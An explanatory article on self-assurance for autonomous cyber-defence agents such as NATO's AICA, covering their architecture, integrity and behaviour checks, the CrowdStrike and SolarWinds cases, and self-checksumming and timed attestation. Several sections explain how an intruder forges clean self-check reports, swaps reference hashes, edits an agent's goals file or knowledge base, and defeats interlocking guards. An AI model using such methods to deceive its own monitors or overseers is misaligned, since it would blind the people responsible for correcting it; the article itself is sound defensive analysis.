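# Self-assurance of autonomous cyber-defence agents

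## Why an autonomous cyber-defence agent has to check itself

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that runs on a computer system, detects attacks against it, and plans and carries out a response largely without human help. Researchers have proposed such agents mainly for machines with no administrator nearby, such as drones, military vehicles, industrial robots and self-driving cars. One function of such an agent is self-assurance, which means checking that its own components are intact and that it behaves as intended. The agent needs these checks because an attacker may gain access to the computer it runs on. An intruder who can alter the defended system may also be able to alter the agent, and an altered agent can keep reporting that the system is secure.

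The term comes from a NATO research group, IST-152, which brought together scientists from 11 countries between 2016 and 2019. The group designed the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the design. It names self-assurance as a part of the agent but leaves its definition to later research.

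### From raising alarms to taking action

Most security software watches for attacks. An intrusion-detection system compares network traffic with known patterns of attack and raises an alert; an antivirus program sets aside files it recognises as malicious. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, summed up the existing tools as firewalls, intrusion detection and alerting, and scripted removal of known malware. Adding artificial intelligence changed little at first. *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a Washington research centre on technology and security, describes a field that concentrated on detection and largely neglected systems able to act without human tasking. Human analysts still had to work out how far an intruder had got, decide what to shut down, and restore the damaged machines.

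AICA is meant to take over that second half of the work. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher", but acknowledges that the distinction is not sharp, since today's tools also block connections and quarantine files. AICA differs from them in how it plans. It predicts what the malware is likely to do next, makes one or more plans, weighs their risks and benefits, and carries out the chosen plan over several steps, adjusting as it goes. If there is no time for that, it falls back on simple rules that pair a condition with an action. Its actions can be drastic, such as stopping processes, cutting connections, reinstalling software or deleting data.

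That authority is one reason the agent's own condition matters so much. Kott and colleagues accept that an action may "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing, and they rely on rules of engagement to limit destructive actions. This reasoning holds only while the agent still follows the rules its designers gave it. Corrupting an AICA is more dangerous than corrupting a tool that only raises alarms, because it gives the intruder control of a program with permission to delete things.

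An example in the architecture shows how the agents should work together. A military vehicle is parked for routine maintenance, and a technician connects a maintenance computer that already carries malware. The malware spreads to the computer that steers the vehicle and scans the internal network for the battle management system, which handles orders and status reports. An agent on the steering computer detects the scan and warns the agents elsewhere in the vehicle. The malware then breaks into the battle management system and changes a configuration file. The agent there detects that the change isn't part of any scheduled maintenance, and diagnostics begin. The agent on the radio has already received the warnings, so the radio accepts no new configuration without special authorisation. The malware spreads no further, and the agents isolate their computers and start recovery.

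All of this depends on accurate warnings. But the agent that raises the first alarm runs on the first computer the malware entered, and in the example the malware never touches the agent.

### The conditions the agent has to work in

Kott and colleagues consider a single vehicle, vessel or drone and assume that malware has already compromised at least one of its computers, or that there is reason to suspect it has. They do not expect the agent to keep intruders out in most cases, but to respond once they are inside.

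Civilian incident data make this a reasonable starting point. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean operatives who had taken IT jobs under false pretences. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, gives a median of only three days across 661 cases, but most of those cases came from smaller organisations, and more than two-thirds came from customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring. A military adversary resembles the spies in Mandiant's data more than the criminals in the Sophos cases, so the longer figure is probably the better guide. On either figure, the intruder has days to study the machine and whatever defends it.

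The second assumption concerns communications. An enemy may jam the radio link, or the crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Kott, whose 2023 chapter extends the idea to civilian machines, adds that malware may cut the link or spoof it by forging messages. Remote analysts then cannot run the defence. They cannot reliably inspect the agent either, because a forged report of good health may look like a real one.

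There is also no expert on the spot. A vehicle crew has neither the skills nor the time for cyber defence, and an unmanned vehicle has no crew. Companies are often in a similar position, because attackers launched 88 per cent of the ransomware in the Sophos data outside local business hours. Mandiant also describes a growing trade in which one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, sometimes in under 30 seconds. An alert that looked minor can therefore turn into a serious compromise before anyone has read it.

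Finally, the malware will look for the agent. Théron and Kott predicted in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) that AICAs would be enemy malware's first target. The closest commercial product to an AICA is endpoint detection and response (EDR), a program on each computer that records activity, reports suspicious events and can block some of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026), researchers at the security firm Halcyon concluded in July 2026 that shutting down EDR before encrypting a victim's files, once a specialist skill, had become standard operating procedure among ransomware groups. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again* says that in 2024 ransomware operators succeeded in disabling security products "at an alarming rate". It also asks defenders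 whether their EDR can detect and report the disabling of its own agent, which is a small part of the self-assurance problem.

Halcyon and Cisco both sell security products, and ransomware gangs differ from a state's cyber force. But if gangs do this routinely, a state adversary will probably do at least as much.

Kott wrote in the 2018 article that the other intelligent machines on a future battlefield cannot survive without the cyber-defence agent, but that none of them can directly help it survive. The agent therefore has to look after itself.

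### Kernel and privilege

Whether an intruder can switch off or alter a defence agent depends on how much authority each has over the machine.

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It schedules programs, allocates memory, and controls their access to the disk, the network and other devices. An ordinary program that needs to open a file or list the running processes sends a request to the kernel and has to rely on the kernel's answer.

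A privilege level is a rank that the processor enforces. Ordinary applications run at the lowest level, user mode. The kernel runs at a higher level, kernel mode, and can read and change their memory. Some machines have more powerful layers, such as a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer. Operating systems also rank user accounts, with an administrator or "root" account at the top. Code with more privilege can generally stop, change or mislead code with less, while the processor blocks the reverse unless someone finds a flaw. The threat that a compromised host poses to the agent therefore depends on the intruder's privilege. An intruder confined to one user's account may be unable to touch an agent that runs with higher privilege, whereas an intruder in the kernel controls much of what the agent can see.

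### Where self-assurance sits in the architecture

Kott and colleagues divide the agent into fourteen components in three classes.

| Class | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Core components | Sensing; world state identification; planning; action selection; action execution | The cycle that runs from observing the system to acting on it |
| Support functions | Collaboration and negotiation; learning; goals management; self-assurance; stealth and security | Functions that serve the core cycle or keep the agent in working order |
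| Data services | World model; current state and history; world dynamics; goals | The agent's stored knowledge of itself, the defended system and the threat |

The core cycle begins with sensing, which collects data from the defended system and from the agent itself. World state identification compares those data with stored patterns to find signs of trouble. Planning proposes responses from a repertoire of actions, action selection checks them against the agent's goals and practical limits, and action execution carries out the chosen action and monitors its effects. The design leaves open whether one program does all this or a team of specialised agents shares the work. For a team, Kott and colleagues ask what happens when an attack disables one specialist and interrupts the cycle.

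The architecture lists self-assurance as a support function separate from "stealth and security". It does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that the two serve different purposes. Stealth and security measures make it less likely that malware will find the agent or succeed against it, while self-assurance checks whether those measures have failed, which remains possible however good they are. The group's requirements support this reading. The agent must resist compromise, but it must also report, on request, data that an outside controller can use to judge its trustworthiness, which would be pointless if the agent were certain to resist compromise.

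Apart from naming self-assurance, the release contains very little about it. Five high-level functions get a chapter each, and self-assurance is not one of them. In the table of research challenges, most components have several entries, many of which name particular algorithms, protocols or technologies. Self-assurance has only one, which calls for a definition and a theory. In the passage on collaboration, Kott and colleagues write that an agent should at least warn other agents, a command centre or a human operator when something threatens its own security. They then state that the release does not describe the agent's security monitoring and management, so the design leaves out how the agent would detect such a threat.

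The design includes some of what an agent would need to check itself. Its sensing takes in descriptions of the agent's internal state, and its world model describes the agent's configuration in both normal and degraded condition, so an implementer could compare the sensed state with the stored description. The design also monitors whether actions ran and what effects they had, and an appendix on security and trust briefly discusses hardware support. None of this explains how an agent could trust the comparison when the malware may have changed the sensing, the stored description or the code that compares them. The group's roadmap leaves the agent's trustworthiness to the third and last phase, about five years into development.

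Théron and Kott used the term again in the same year, in a list of twelve research challenges that includes "autonomous self-engineering and self-assurance". They explain that agents will stay in service for varying periods with unreliable communications, so they must be able to adapt their own code, algorithms or rules as circumstances and threats change. This explains the need for self-engineering, but not what self-assurance adds. The pairing still makes sense, because an agent that rewrites itself needs some way to tell its own changes from an intruder's.

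### Hashes and signatures

The standard tools for detecting altered software are the hash and the digital signature.

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different result. A defender who recorded a program's hash while the program was intact can compute it again later and compare the two values. An attacker searching blindly for a different program with the same hash would need around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

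To create a digital signature, the signer computes a hash of the data and uses a private key to produce the signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. A signature protects a program better than a hash alone. An intruder who replaces the program can also replace a hash stored next to it, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new program without the private key. The checker still needs a genuine copy of the public key and unaltered checking code.

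A valid signature also does not mean that the software is harmless. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders planted malicious code in a company's network-management product before the company signed it. The signatures were valid, and customers installed the compromised software. Xu cites this attack in a chapter on development challenges in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (Kott, ed., 2023), and warns that attackers could compromise AICAs in the same way during deployment, before the agents have done any work.

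Self-engineering causes a different problem, because both tools compare a current state with an approved version. An agent that has legitimately rewritten one of its rules fails that comparison, just as a tampered-with agent does, unless someone or something approves the new version.

### What has been built since

The first implementation of the architecture was AICAproto21, which an international working group built during 2021 for demonstration to NATO's communications agency. Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues (2023), in *Case Study A*, a chapter of the volume Kott edited, describe it as a minimum viable product. It consists of standard open-source programs in containers, which are isolated software packages that share one operating system. Inside are six "micro-agents":

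- an offline loader, which reads a configuration file at start-up;
- a decision-making engine, which coordinates the others;
- a behaviour engine, which rules on whether an action is acceptable;
- a knowledge base, which stores the approved response to each kind of event;
- an online-learning component, present only as a placeholder;
- a collaboration component, which exchanges information with outside systems.

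The demonstration uses one simple attack. An attacker's machine scans a web server to see which services it offers, and an intrusion-detection system writes an alert to a log file. The collaboration micro-agent reads the alert and passes it to the decision-making engine, which looks up the approved response and checks that the rules permit it. The only response available is to send the attacker's traffic to a honeypot, a decoy machine, for five minutes. The agent logs in to the web server and makes the change, and the attacker's next visit goes to the decoy.

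AICAproto21 has no self-assurance component, and the plans for extending it cover new platforms, learning and reasoning, and a wider range of attacks and responses, but not self-assurance. Leaving it out was reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the agent does not check that the alerts in the shared log are real, or that the configuration file and the rules are the ones its developers wrote. An intruder who changed the stored responses could change what the agent did about every alert, and no component is designed to detect this.

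An AICA prototype then took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Tallinn in 2022. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) reports that six teams each defended a network with a simulated small power grid, and that three teams, chosen at random, received the agent. The researchers judged its contribution from the teams' own reports and from how long the systems stayed up. Three teams with the agent and three without are too few to show much about its effectiveness, and neither measure would show whether the agent itself had stayed intact.

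More recent agents use two newer techniques. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, usually in a simulated network. CSET judged the early results rudimentary but the obstacles surmountable. The second is the large language model, which has been used for planning in exercises. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's defence plans with those of 17 human teams at Locked Shields 2025, another exercise run from Tallinn. It found that the agent could speed up planning considerably, but that people were still needed to handle a complex operating environment. That agent advises a commander rather than running on a contested machine with the power to change it, so the trial did not raise the problem that self-assurance is meant to solve.

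QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a six-phase process for testing cyber-defence agents meant for military platforms, developed for the British government's defence laboratory as part of the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. QinetiQ applied it to agents that another organisation had trained from data. The testers work in repeated cycles, identifying risks and gathering evidence on whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose. Such external assurance can establish how an agent behaves under test, but it cannot replace checking the agent after an intruder has reached the machine it runs on.

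None of these prototypes and trials shows evidence of a self-assurance function, though only AICAproto21 has a public component list detailed enough to confirm this. Outside testing also has limits, which Xu describes in the volume Kott edited. A certificate gives little assurance if the testers' threat model is incomplete, and testers cannot try every case. Teams of agents are even harder to test because their behaviour depends on how the agents interact. According to Xu, nobody has yet systematically investigated how to test and certify a team when an attacker has already compromised some of its members.

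## Intact parts and intended behaviour

In self-assurance, an agent checks two claims about itself while it is in service, on the machine where it runs. The integrity claim is that every component matches a version that an authorised person has approved. The behaviour claim is that the agent behaves as its designers and operators intend.

The agent has n components, numbered from 1 to n. The state of component i at time t is sᵢ(t), and Aᵢ(t) is the set of states approved for it at that time. The integrity claim holds at time t if sᵢ(t) belongs to Aᵢ(t) for every component. The history h(t) is everything the agent has observed and done up to time t, and B is the set of histories that the designers and operators would accept. The behaviour claim holds at time t if h(t) belongs to B.

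The approved set changes over time because an update adds a version and a recall removes one. B contains whole histories because whether an action is right often depends on what happened before it. For example, deleting a file may be correct if the agent has just found malware in it, but may be sabotage if it has not.

Approval happens when somebody signs a release or loads a file, whether or not they have understood everything in it. Intention is harder to determine because it includes wishes that nobody wrote down. For example, a specification for a security program may omit the rule "do not crash the computer", even though everyone involved intends it. Any written specification therefore only approximates B.

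Designers and operators may also want different things. Kott expects human supervisors to change an agent's goals, criteria and constraints while it runs, so the operators' intentions can come to differ from the designers'. The simplest way to settle such conflicts is for designers to set outer limits and operators to choose missions within them. An agent that obeys an order outside those limits then fails the behaviour claim, even if a legitimate operator gave the order.

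### Théron's account of self-assurance

MASCARA, short for Multi Agent System Centric AICA Reference Architecture, is a later version of the AICA design in which each agent is a team of small cooperating programs. The AICAproto21 prototype follows this design. Théron describes MASCARA in *Alternative Architectural Approaches*, a chapter of the volume Kott edited. The chapter does not define self-assurance, but it comes close in its list of research challenges, where Théron suggests that agents left without updates for long periods could "reassess their own performance as well as their own reliability, integrity, etc."

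Integrity in that list corresponds to the integrity claim. Performance and reliability overlap with the behaviour claim but do not cover it, since an agent that pursued an intruder's goals quickly and without errors would score well on both. The purpose also differs, because Théron wants to prevent a decline in the agent's efficiency as conditions change, and the passage does not mention an attacker. An intruder may work hard to hide what has happened to the agent, which software that is merely out of date does not do.

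MASCARA's list of components does not include self-assurance. The nearest component is the agent behaviour engine, which regulates what the agent may do and enforces its goals and rules. A separate action monitor checks whether outside tools carry out the agent's plans. Both support the behaviour claim. The chapter gives the integrity claim less attention, because its security requirement is mainly about confidentiality and the remedies it proposes are encryption and trust-checking.

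### Why neither claim implies the other

An agent can satisfy one claim and fail the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | The agent behaves as intended | The agent does not behave as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Every component matches an approved version | Normal operation: AICAproto21 learns of a scan and redirects the attacker to a decoy | CrowdStrike, July 2024: a genuine update crashed the computers it was meant to protect. SolarWinds: correctly signed software contained an intruder's code |
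| Some component does not match | A technician installs the developer's genuine new release before anyone has approved it for that machine. The hash changes, but the agent works properly | An enemy edits the goals file, and the agent follows the new goals |

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, an EDR product with a component in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a new file of detection rules, and computers that received it began to crash.

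CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February of that year, when the company added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the rules issued on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. To check it, the program read past the end of the list in memory, which crashed the operating system.

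CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all 12 of its automated test cases used the wildcard. A separate tool validated each new rule file on the assumption that 21 values would arrive, as the definition specified. Microsoft's certification programme tested each release of the program with the rule files current at the time, so it could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote later.

Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. CrowdStrike said that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

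None of this involved tampering. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), a reply to claims that attackers could exploit the bug, explains that the program downloads each rule file and its SHA-256 hash over an authenticated connection and confirms that they match. It then stores the hash and repeats the comparison before loading the file from disk. The faulty file was the one the company had issued, so it should have passed both comparisons. After the repair, the program confirms, before it reads a value, that the value exists and that the number of values supplied is the number the rules expect. This checks what the program is about to do, and works whether or not the file is genuine.

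CrowdStrike's failure was an accident, but an attacker can produce the same combination deliberately. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders' code carried the company's own signature. A deliberate attack is more dangerous for a defence agent because a crash is obvious, whereas an attacker whose code has passed approval has a strong reason to keep the agent's behaviour looking normal. Théron and Kott expected enemies to attack autonomous military systems this way, by infiltrating the engineering supply chain or maintenance contractors.

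The integrity claim would imply the behaviour claim only if every approved combination of components behaved acceptably for every possible input. The people who approve a release would have to establish this beforehand. They rarely can for all but small programs, and CrowdStrike missed a case that depended on one field.

The inference also fails in the other direction. In the technician's case, a hash comparison rightly raises an alarm, because nobody has approved the new release for that machine. But if the operators had approved it and forgotten to update the reference value, the approved hash that the agent compares against, the component would be intact and the alarm would be false. An agent that cannot contact its operators cannot tell these two situations apart. The developer's signature would show that the release is genuine, but not whether the operators had accepted it.

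Backdoors are another reason that good behaviour is weak evidence of integrity. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so an agent with one can behave acceptably until the trigger arrives.

### What has to be checked

The integrity claim covers every part that can affect what the agent does, including its information and tools as well as its program.

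| Part | What "intact" means | Who or what could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The files on disk and the running copy come from an approved release | The developer or a remote controller, through updates; a maintenance technician; another agent; an intruder with enough privilege |
| Learned model | Its numerical weights are the approved ones, or an approved learning process produced them from genuine data | Suppliers of training data; the agent's own learning; an intruder who edits the file or stages misleading events |
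| Knowledge base | Its entries about the system, the threats and the effects of actions come from approved sources | Staff who load it before a mission; the agent's own learning; other agents; an intruder |
| Goals | The mission, limits and rules of engagement are those that an authorised person or process last set | Operators; in some designs the agent's own learning; an intruder who can write to the file |
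| Memory | Working data and records of past events have changed only through the agent's normal operation | The agent; an intruder in the kernel; a hardware fault |
| Sensor inputs | Each reading or log entry reports what the sensor registered, at the time stated | An intruder who controls the sensor, the log or the kernel |
| Effectors, the tools through which the agent acts | Each command has its normal effect, and the status report is true | Administrators who reconfigure the tool; an intruder who controls it |
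| Keys | Their values are unchanged, and only authorised parties hold them | Whoever manages the keys; an intruder who replaces or copies them |

Code is the easiest of these to check, because it should not change between updates. Kott and colleagues give the agent an integrity check for the machine it defends. The check periodically examines critical files and compares the file system with lists of permitted and forbidden items. An implementer could also use it on the agent's own files, although an intruder might then attack the check.

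Other agents can also change an agent's code. In a fictional 28-second combat scenario in an appendix to the architecture, an agent receives a late message with an invalid signature from a neighbouring agent, concludes that the neighbour may be compromised, and overwrites it with a fresh copy of itself. This ability would be useful in an emergency, but an intruder who captured one agent and its credentials might be able to use it to replace healthy agents.

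For a learned model, the meaning of "intact" depends on when the agent learns. Kott and colleagues allow for an agent that learns nothing during a mission and relies on databases loaded beforehand. Its model should stay the same, so a hash can reveal any change. They also describe an agent that learns only to collect information for reports, and the part of its model that guides its actions should still stay fixed. The most ambitious version keeps learning in the field and changes its own goals and policies, so there is no fixed reference value to check its model against. Someone would have to show that the approved learning process had produced the current model from genuine experience, and an enemy can distort that experience without touching a file.

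An intruder can redirect the agent by altering its knowledge base without changing the stored responses. MASCARA's knowledge base also records the expected effects and rewards of each countermeasure. An intruder who raised the recorded reward for shutting down a healthy program could lead the agent to choose that action, even though the planning code remained exactly as approved.

Sensor inputs have no reference value, because they have to change. In the AICA design, the agent's data services check that incoming records follow rules of format and consistency. This catches garbled records but not a false record in the correct format. Effectors create a similar difficulty. The agent monitors whether each action is done, not done or wrongly done, and adjusts its plan unless the result is "done", but an intruder who controls the effector can return "done" every time.

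Keys are unusual because an attacker can compromise them without altering them. Copying a key leaves the original, and its hash, exactly as they were. The theft may even take place on another machine. One scheme that Kott and colleagues suggest for small devices gives each device m keys, drawn at random from a pool of S. Two devices can communicate securely if they have at least one key in common, and the probability of this is

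p = 1 − C(S − m, m) / C(S, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of 10,000 keys, 83 keys per device give two devices about an even chance of sharing one. An enemy who captures a single device obtains 83 keys, or 0.83 per cent of the pool, and other devices may be using some of the same keys. An agent far away can therefore lose the secrecy of a key although nobody has touched its files.

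### Self-defence, stealth, testing and fault tolerance

Self-defence means acting against a threat to the agent, for instance by stopping a process that tries to delete its files. Self-assurance means judging the agent's condition. An agent that has defended itself successfully may still be compromised, because it may have stopped one attack and missed another.

Stealth can conflict with self-assurance. Kott and colleagues list the agent's memory size, processing power and communication needs as risks to its stealth. Self-checks use memory and processing time, and reporting their results requires communication, so an agent that checks itself very often may be easier to find.

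Testing before deployment examines a version of the software on inputs that the testers chose, whereas self-assurance concerns how one installed copy behaves now, on inputs that an enemy may have chosen. CrowdStrike's program had passed its release tests about five months before the crash, but those tests could not show how it would handle a rule that did not yet exist.

Fault tolerance keeps a system working when parts of it fail, usually by duplicating them. Suppose three copies of a component vote on each decision, and each copy fails independently with a probability of 1 per cent. The vote can go wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. This benefit depends on the failures being independent, but an intruder who can alter one copy can probably alter the others by the same method, so that all three give the same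 wrong answer.

The same weakness affects a proposal in Théron's chapter to clone an agent's component programs and keep mirrored copies with synchronised data. This would help if an attacker disabled one copy. If the attacker edited the goals instead, synchronisation could copy the edit to the mirror.

### A vehicle out of radio contact

For example, an unmanned ground vehicle might carry supplies through contested territory. It has separate computers for steering, navigation and radio, and an AICA runs on the navigation computer. Before departure, the operators load a goals file containing the agent's mission and limits onto that computer. The agent must keep the vehicle's computers working until the vehicle arrives, and must not stop the navigation program while the vehicle is moving. The operators also store the file's SHA-256 hash there as a reference value. The vehicle then drives for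 six hours without radio contact.

Two hours later the agent finds signs of an intruder on the navigation computer but has not determined what privileges the intruder has. A log entry shows that a program with administrator rights opened the goals file for writing, but not what the program wrote. The file matches the stored hash, but this is weak evidence that the file is intact, because an intruder with administrator rights could have replaced the hash too.

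The explanation may be innocent. An operator may have sent a last-minute change, with a new hash, just before the link was lost. If the agent can learn new goals, its own learning component may have updated the file. But the intruder may instead have removed the rule about the navigation program. A forged alert that blames the program for an attack could then be enough to make the agent stop it and strand the vehicle.

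If the agent rejects a genuine change, it disobeys its operators. If it stops acting whenever the file is in doubt, an intruder can disable the vehicle's defences just by opening the file. The agent may also not notice the physical consequences of a bad decision, since Kott and colleagues leave other systems to detect abnormal behaviour by the vehicle itself.

If an intruder edited the agent's goals file, checking the code would not reveal the change, because the planning component and the component that compares each plan with the goals could both still match their approved versions. Checking the agent's conduct against the file would not reveal it either, because the agent would be obeying the edited file. The agent needs evidence of what its operators approved, and the intruder must not have been able to change that evidence too.

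## What a program can and cannot learn by checking itself

An agent that checks its own code compares it with a reference value, but an intruder may control the machine that holds both. The vehicle's agent had the same problem with its goals file. Self-checks still detect many kinds of damage, but their value against a particular intruder depends on how hard it would be for that intruder to forge a clean result.

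### Hashing one's own code

In a basic self-check, a routine inside the program hashes the program's instructions and compares the result with a reference value that the developer computed from the finished program. If the two differ, the program reacts, for instance by logging the change, restoring a clean copy or stopping. The developer has to keep the reference value outside the hashed code, because inserting it there would change the hash.

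*Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) describes a checking routine only eight instructions long. The routine computes a checksum, a simpler fingerprint than a hash, by adding up the protected code in four-byte groups. It does this in a register, a small store inside the processor, whose value the program needs to find its working data. The routine subtracts the expected total from the register, then adds each group of bytes to it. If the code is unaltered, the additions cancel the subtraction and the program carries on. Almost any alteration leaves a wrong value in the register, and the program crashes.

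The design deliberately has no instruction that decides whether the check has passed. Chang and Atallah were writing about people who remove copy protection from commercial software. A typical program, however long its check took, ended the check with one instruction that decided whether to continue, and an attacker only had to replace that instruction.

The argument against trusting a self-check has two premises and a conclusion:

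1. The check runs on a machine that the attacker may control.
2. Whoever controls the machine controls what the check reads and what it reports.
3. A clean result is therefore no evidence that such an attacker is absent.

An intruder in the kernel is the clearest example of the second premise. When the routine reads the program file, the kernel can supply the original while the processor runs an altered version. The intruder can also replace the reference value with the hash of the altered code, or change the routine's report from "failed" to "clean". A stronger hash function prevents none of these attacks, because none of them requires a different program with the same hash.

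### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the agent is compromised. Let c be the probability that a compromised agent reports "clean", and s the probability that a sound agent does. After a clean report, the probability of compromise is

P(compromised | clean) = cp / (cp + s(1 − p)).

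Suppose that p, the prior probability of compromise, is 10 per cent and that a sound agent reports "clean" 99 per cent of the time. If c, the probability that a compromised agent reports "clean", is only 5 per cent, a clean report reduces the probability of compromise from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If an intruder forges the reports so that c is also 99 per cent, the formula gives 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.891), which is still 10 per cent, and further reports of the same kind would not change it.

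If sound and compromised agents raised alarms equally often, an alarm would be uninformative too. In practice, alarms are informative because many things that corrupt an agent cannot forge its reports. Suppose half of the 10 per cent comes from an intruder in the kernel who always forges a clean report, and the other half comes from hardware faults and less privileged intruders, which the check detects 95 per cent of the time.

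| State of the agent | Before the check | After a clean report | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 94.4% | 15.9% |
| Altered by a fault or a less privileged intruder | 5% | 0.3% | 84.1% |
| Altered by an intruder in the kernel | 5% | 5.3% | 0% |

An alarm raises the probability of compromise from 10 to 84 per cent. A clean report lowers it to 5.6 per cent. Nearly all of that remaining probability comes from the kernel intruder, which has become slightly more likely because the other explanations have become less likely. The zero in the last column is based on the assumption that this intruder never wants an alarm. An intruder who knew that the agent shuts down after a failed check might trigger an alarm on purpose.

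### Faults and weaker intruders

The first premise is often false. A failing disk or an interrupted update can damage an agent's code, but neither will then tamper with the check. An intruder confined to an ordinary user account may be able to alter one badly protected file but not the agent's memory or the data the kernel returns. A simple hash comparison detects all of these changes.

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) makes a similar distinction between rootkits, which are tools that give an intruder privileged access and hide it. Some rootkits replace ordinary system programs, such as the one that lists running processes, to hide the intruder's own processes. An intact kernel can detect these by comparing the programs with known good copies. Other rootkits alter the kernel itself, so defenders can no longer rely on it to find them. Administrators sometimes run Tripwire, a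 file-checking tool, from read-only media so that an intruder cannot modify it. This protects the tool, but it still relies on the kernel to read the files it checks.

AICA designers assume that a capable military enemy is already inside the machine, so they have to expect intruders in the kernel. Self-hashing takes little computation and is worth including, but it works best against intruders without kernel access, who are less dangerous.

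### Interlocking checks

The second premise is true in principle, but forging a result takes effort, and a defender can make it take more. Chang and Atallah tried to do this for software running on a computer the attacker owns, where the attacker can examine the program at leisure. They spread many small checks, called guards, through the program. Some guards compute checksums of other pieces of code, while others overwrite a piece of code with a clean copy just before it runs. The guards also protect one another. In one example, a guard repairs a sensitive piece of code before it runs, and two others check the repaired code afterwards. A fourth guard repairs one of those two checkers before it runs. If the guards form a closed ring, an attacker has to disable all of them at once.

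An automated tool inserted the guards into three ordinary programs, including the file compressor gzip. The programs ran at most 4.9 per cent slower when each guard ran only once, and up to 32 per cent slower when the guards ran every time execution reached them. The experiments did not measure how much effort an attacker would need to remove the guards, so the claim that they are hard to remove rests on argument. Chang and Atallah wanted only to "raise the bar" for long enough that a company could sell a new product before anyone cracked it.

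*A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, Van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2004) later showed that ordinary features of many modern processors allow automated attacks that defeat self-checksumming programs, including those with guards.

Even without that result, guards would suit a defence agent less well than a commercial product. A software company gains from every month that cracking is delayed, but an enemy who captures one vehicle can study its agent for years before attacking the others. Protecting each copy differently, as Chang and Atallah recommend, would reduce this danger. They also advise delaying a guard's reaction to tampering until the attacker can no longer tell what caused it, and they favour a crash that is hard to trace. This frustrates a software pirate, but a defence agent that crashes for no apparent reason leaves its vehicle undefended.

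### Timed challenges

Forging a result also takes time, which an outside computer can measure. In Pioneer, a system that Seshadri and colleagues built, a computer that the defender trusts sends the suspect machine a random number, so that an intruder cannot prepare the answer in advance. A routine on the suspect machine reads its own instructions in an order that depends on the random number, and combines them into a checksum. An intruder who has altered the routine can still produce the correct checksum by redirecting every read to a clean copy kept elsewhere, but this adds a little work to each pass through a loop that runs millions of times. The trusted computer rejects a checksum that is wrong or that arrives later than the genuine routine's known running time on that processor allows. If the checksum passes, the routine hashes a larger program, sends the hash to the trusted computer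 and starts the program.

The number of passes has to be large enough for the delay to show. Suppose that an ideal intruder could save a seconds elsewhere, by having no network delay and by loading the data into the processor's fastest memory beforehand. If the processor runs c cycles per second and forgery costs o extra cycles per pass, the number of passes n must satisfy

n > c × a / o.

On the test machine, c was 2.8 billion, a was 0.2516 milliseconds and o was 0.6, so the loop needed about 1.17 million passes. Seshadri and colleagues used 2.5 million to allow for variation in the network. The genuine routine then took just under 50 milliseconds, and forgery added about half a millisecond.

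Seshadri and colleagues tested the system for two hours at each of two locations on a local network, alternating genuine and forged answers. The trusted computer caught every forgery, but at the second location it also rejected 5 of the 60 genuine answers because variations in network delay made them late. If the prior probability of compromise is 10 per cent, then by Bayes' rule one late answer at that location raises it to only 57 per cent. The researchers expected better estimates of the network delay to remove these false alarms.

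An agent cannot run this test on itself, because an intruder who controls the machine can falsify its clock. The test also depends on several assumptions. The trusted computer must have a record of the suspect machine's exact processor, clock speed and memory delay. The suspect machine must have a single processor running at its normal speed, and must be unable to get the answer from a faster computer. The intruder must not have modified the hardware or the firmware, which is the software built into devices such as network cards. The genuine routine must also be the fastest possible way of computing the checksum, since an intruder with a faster one could use the time saved to forge the result. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to prove this for their routine.

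Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) built working attacks against software-only checks on commercially available sensors, including attacks on two specific schemes. They argued that the flaws would be hard to fix.

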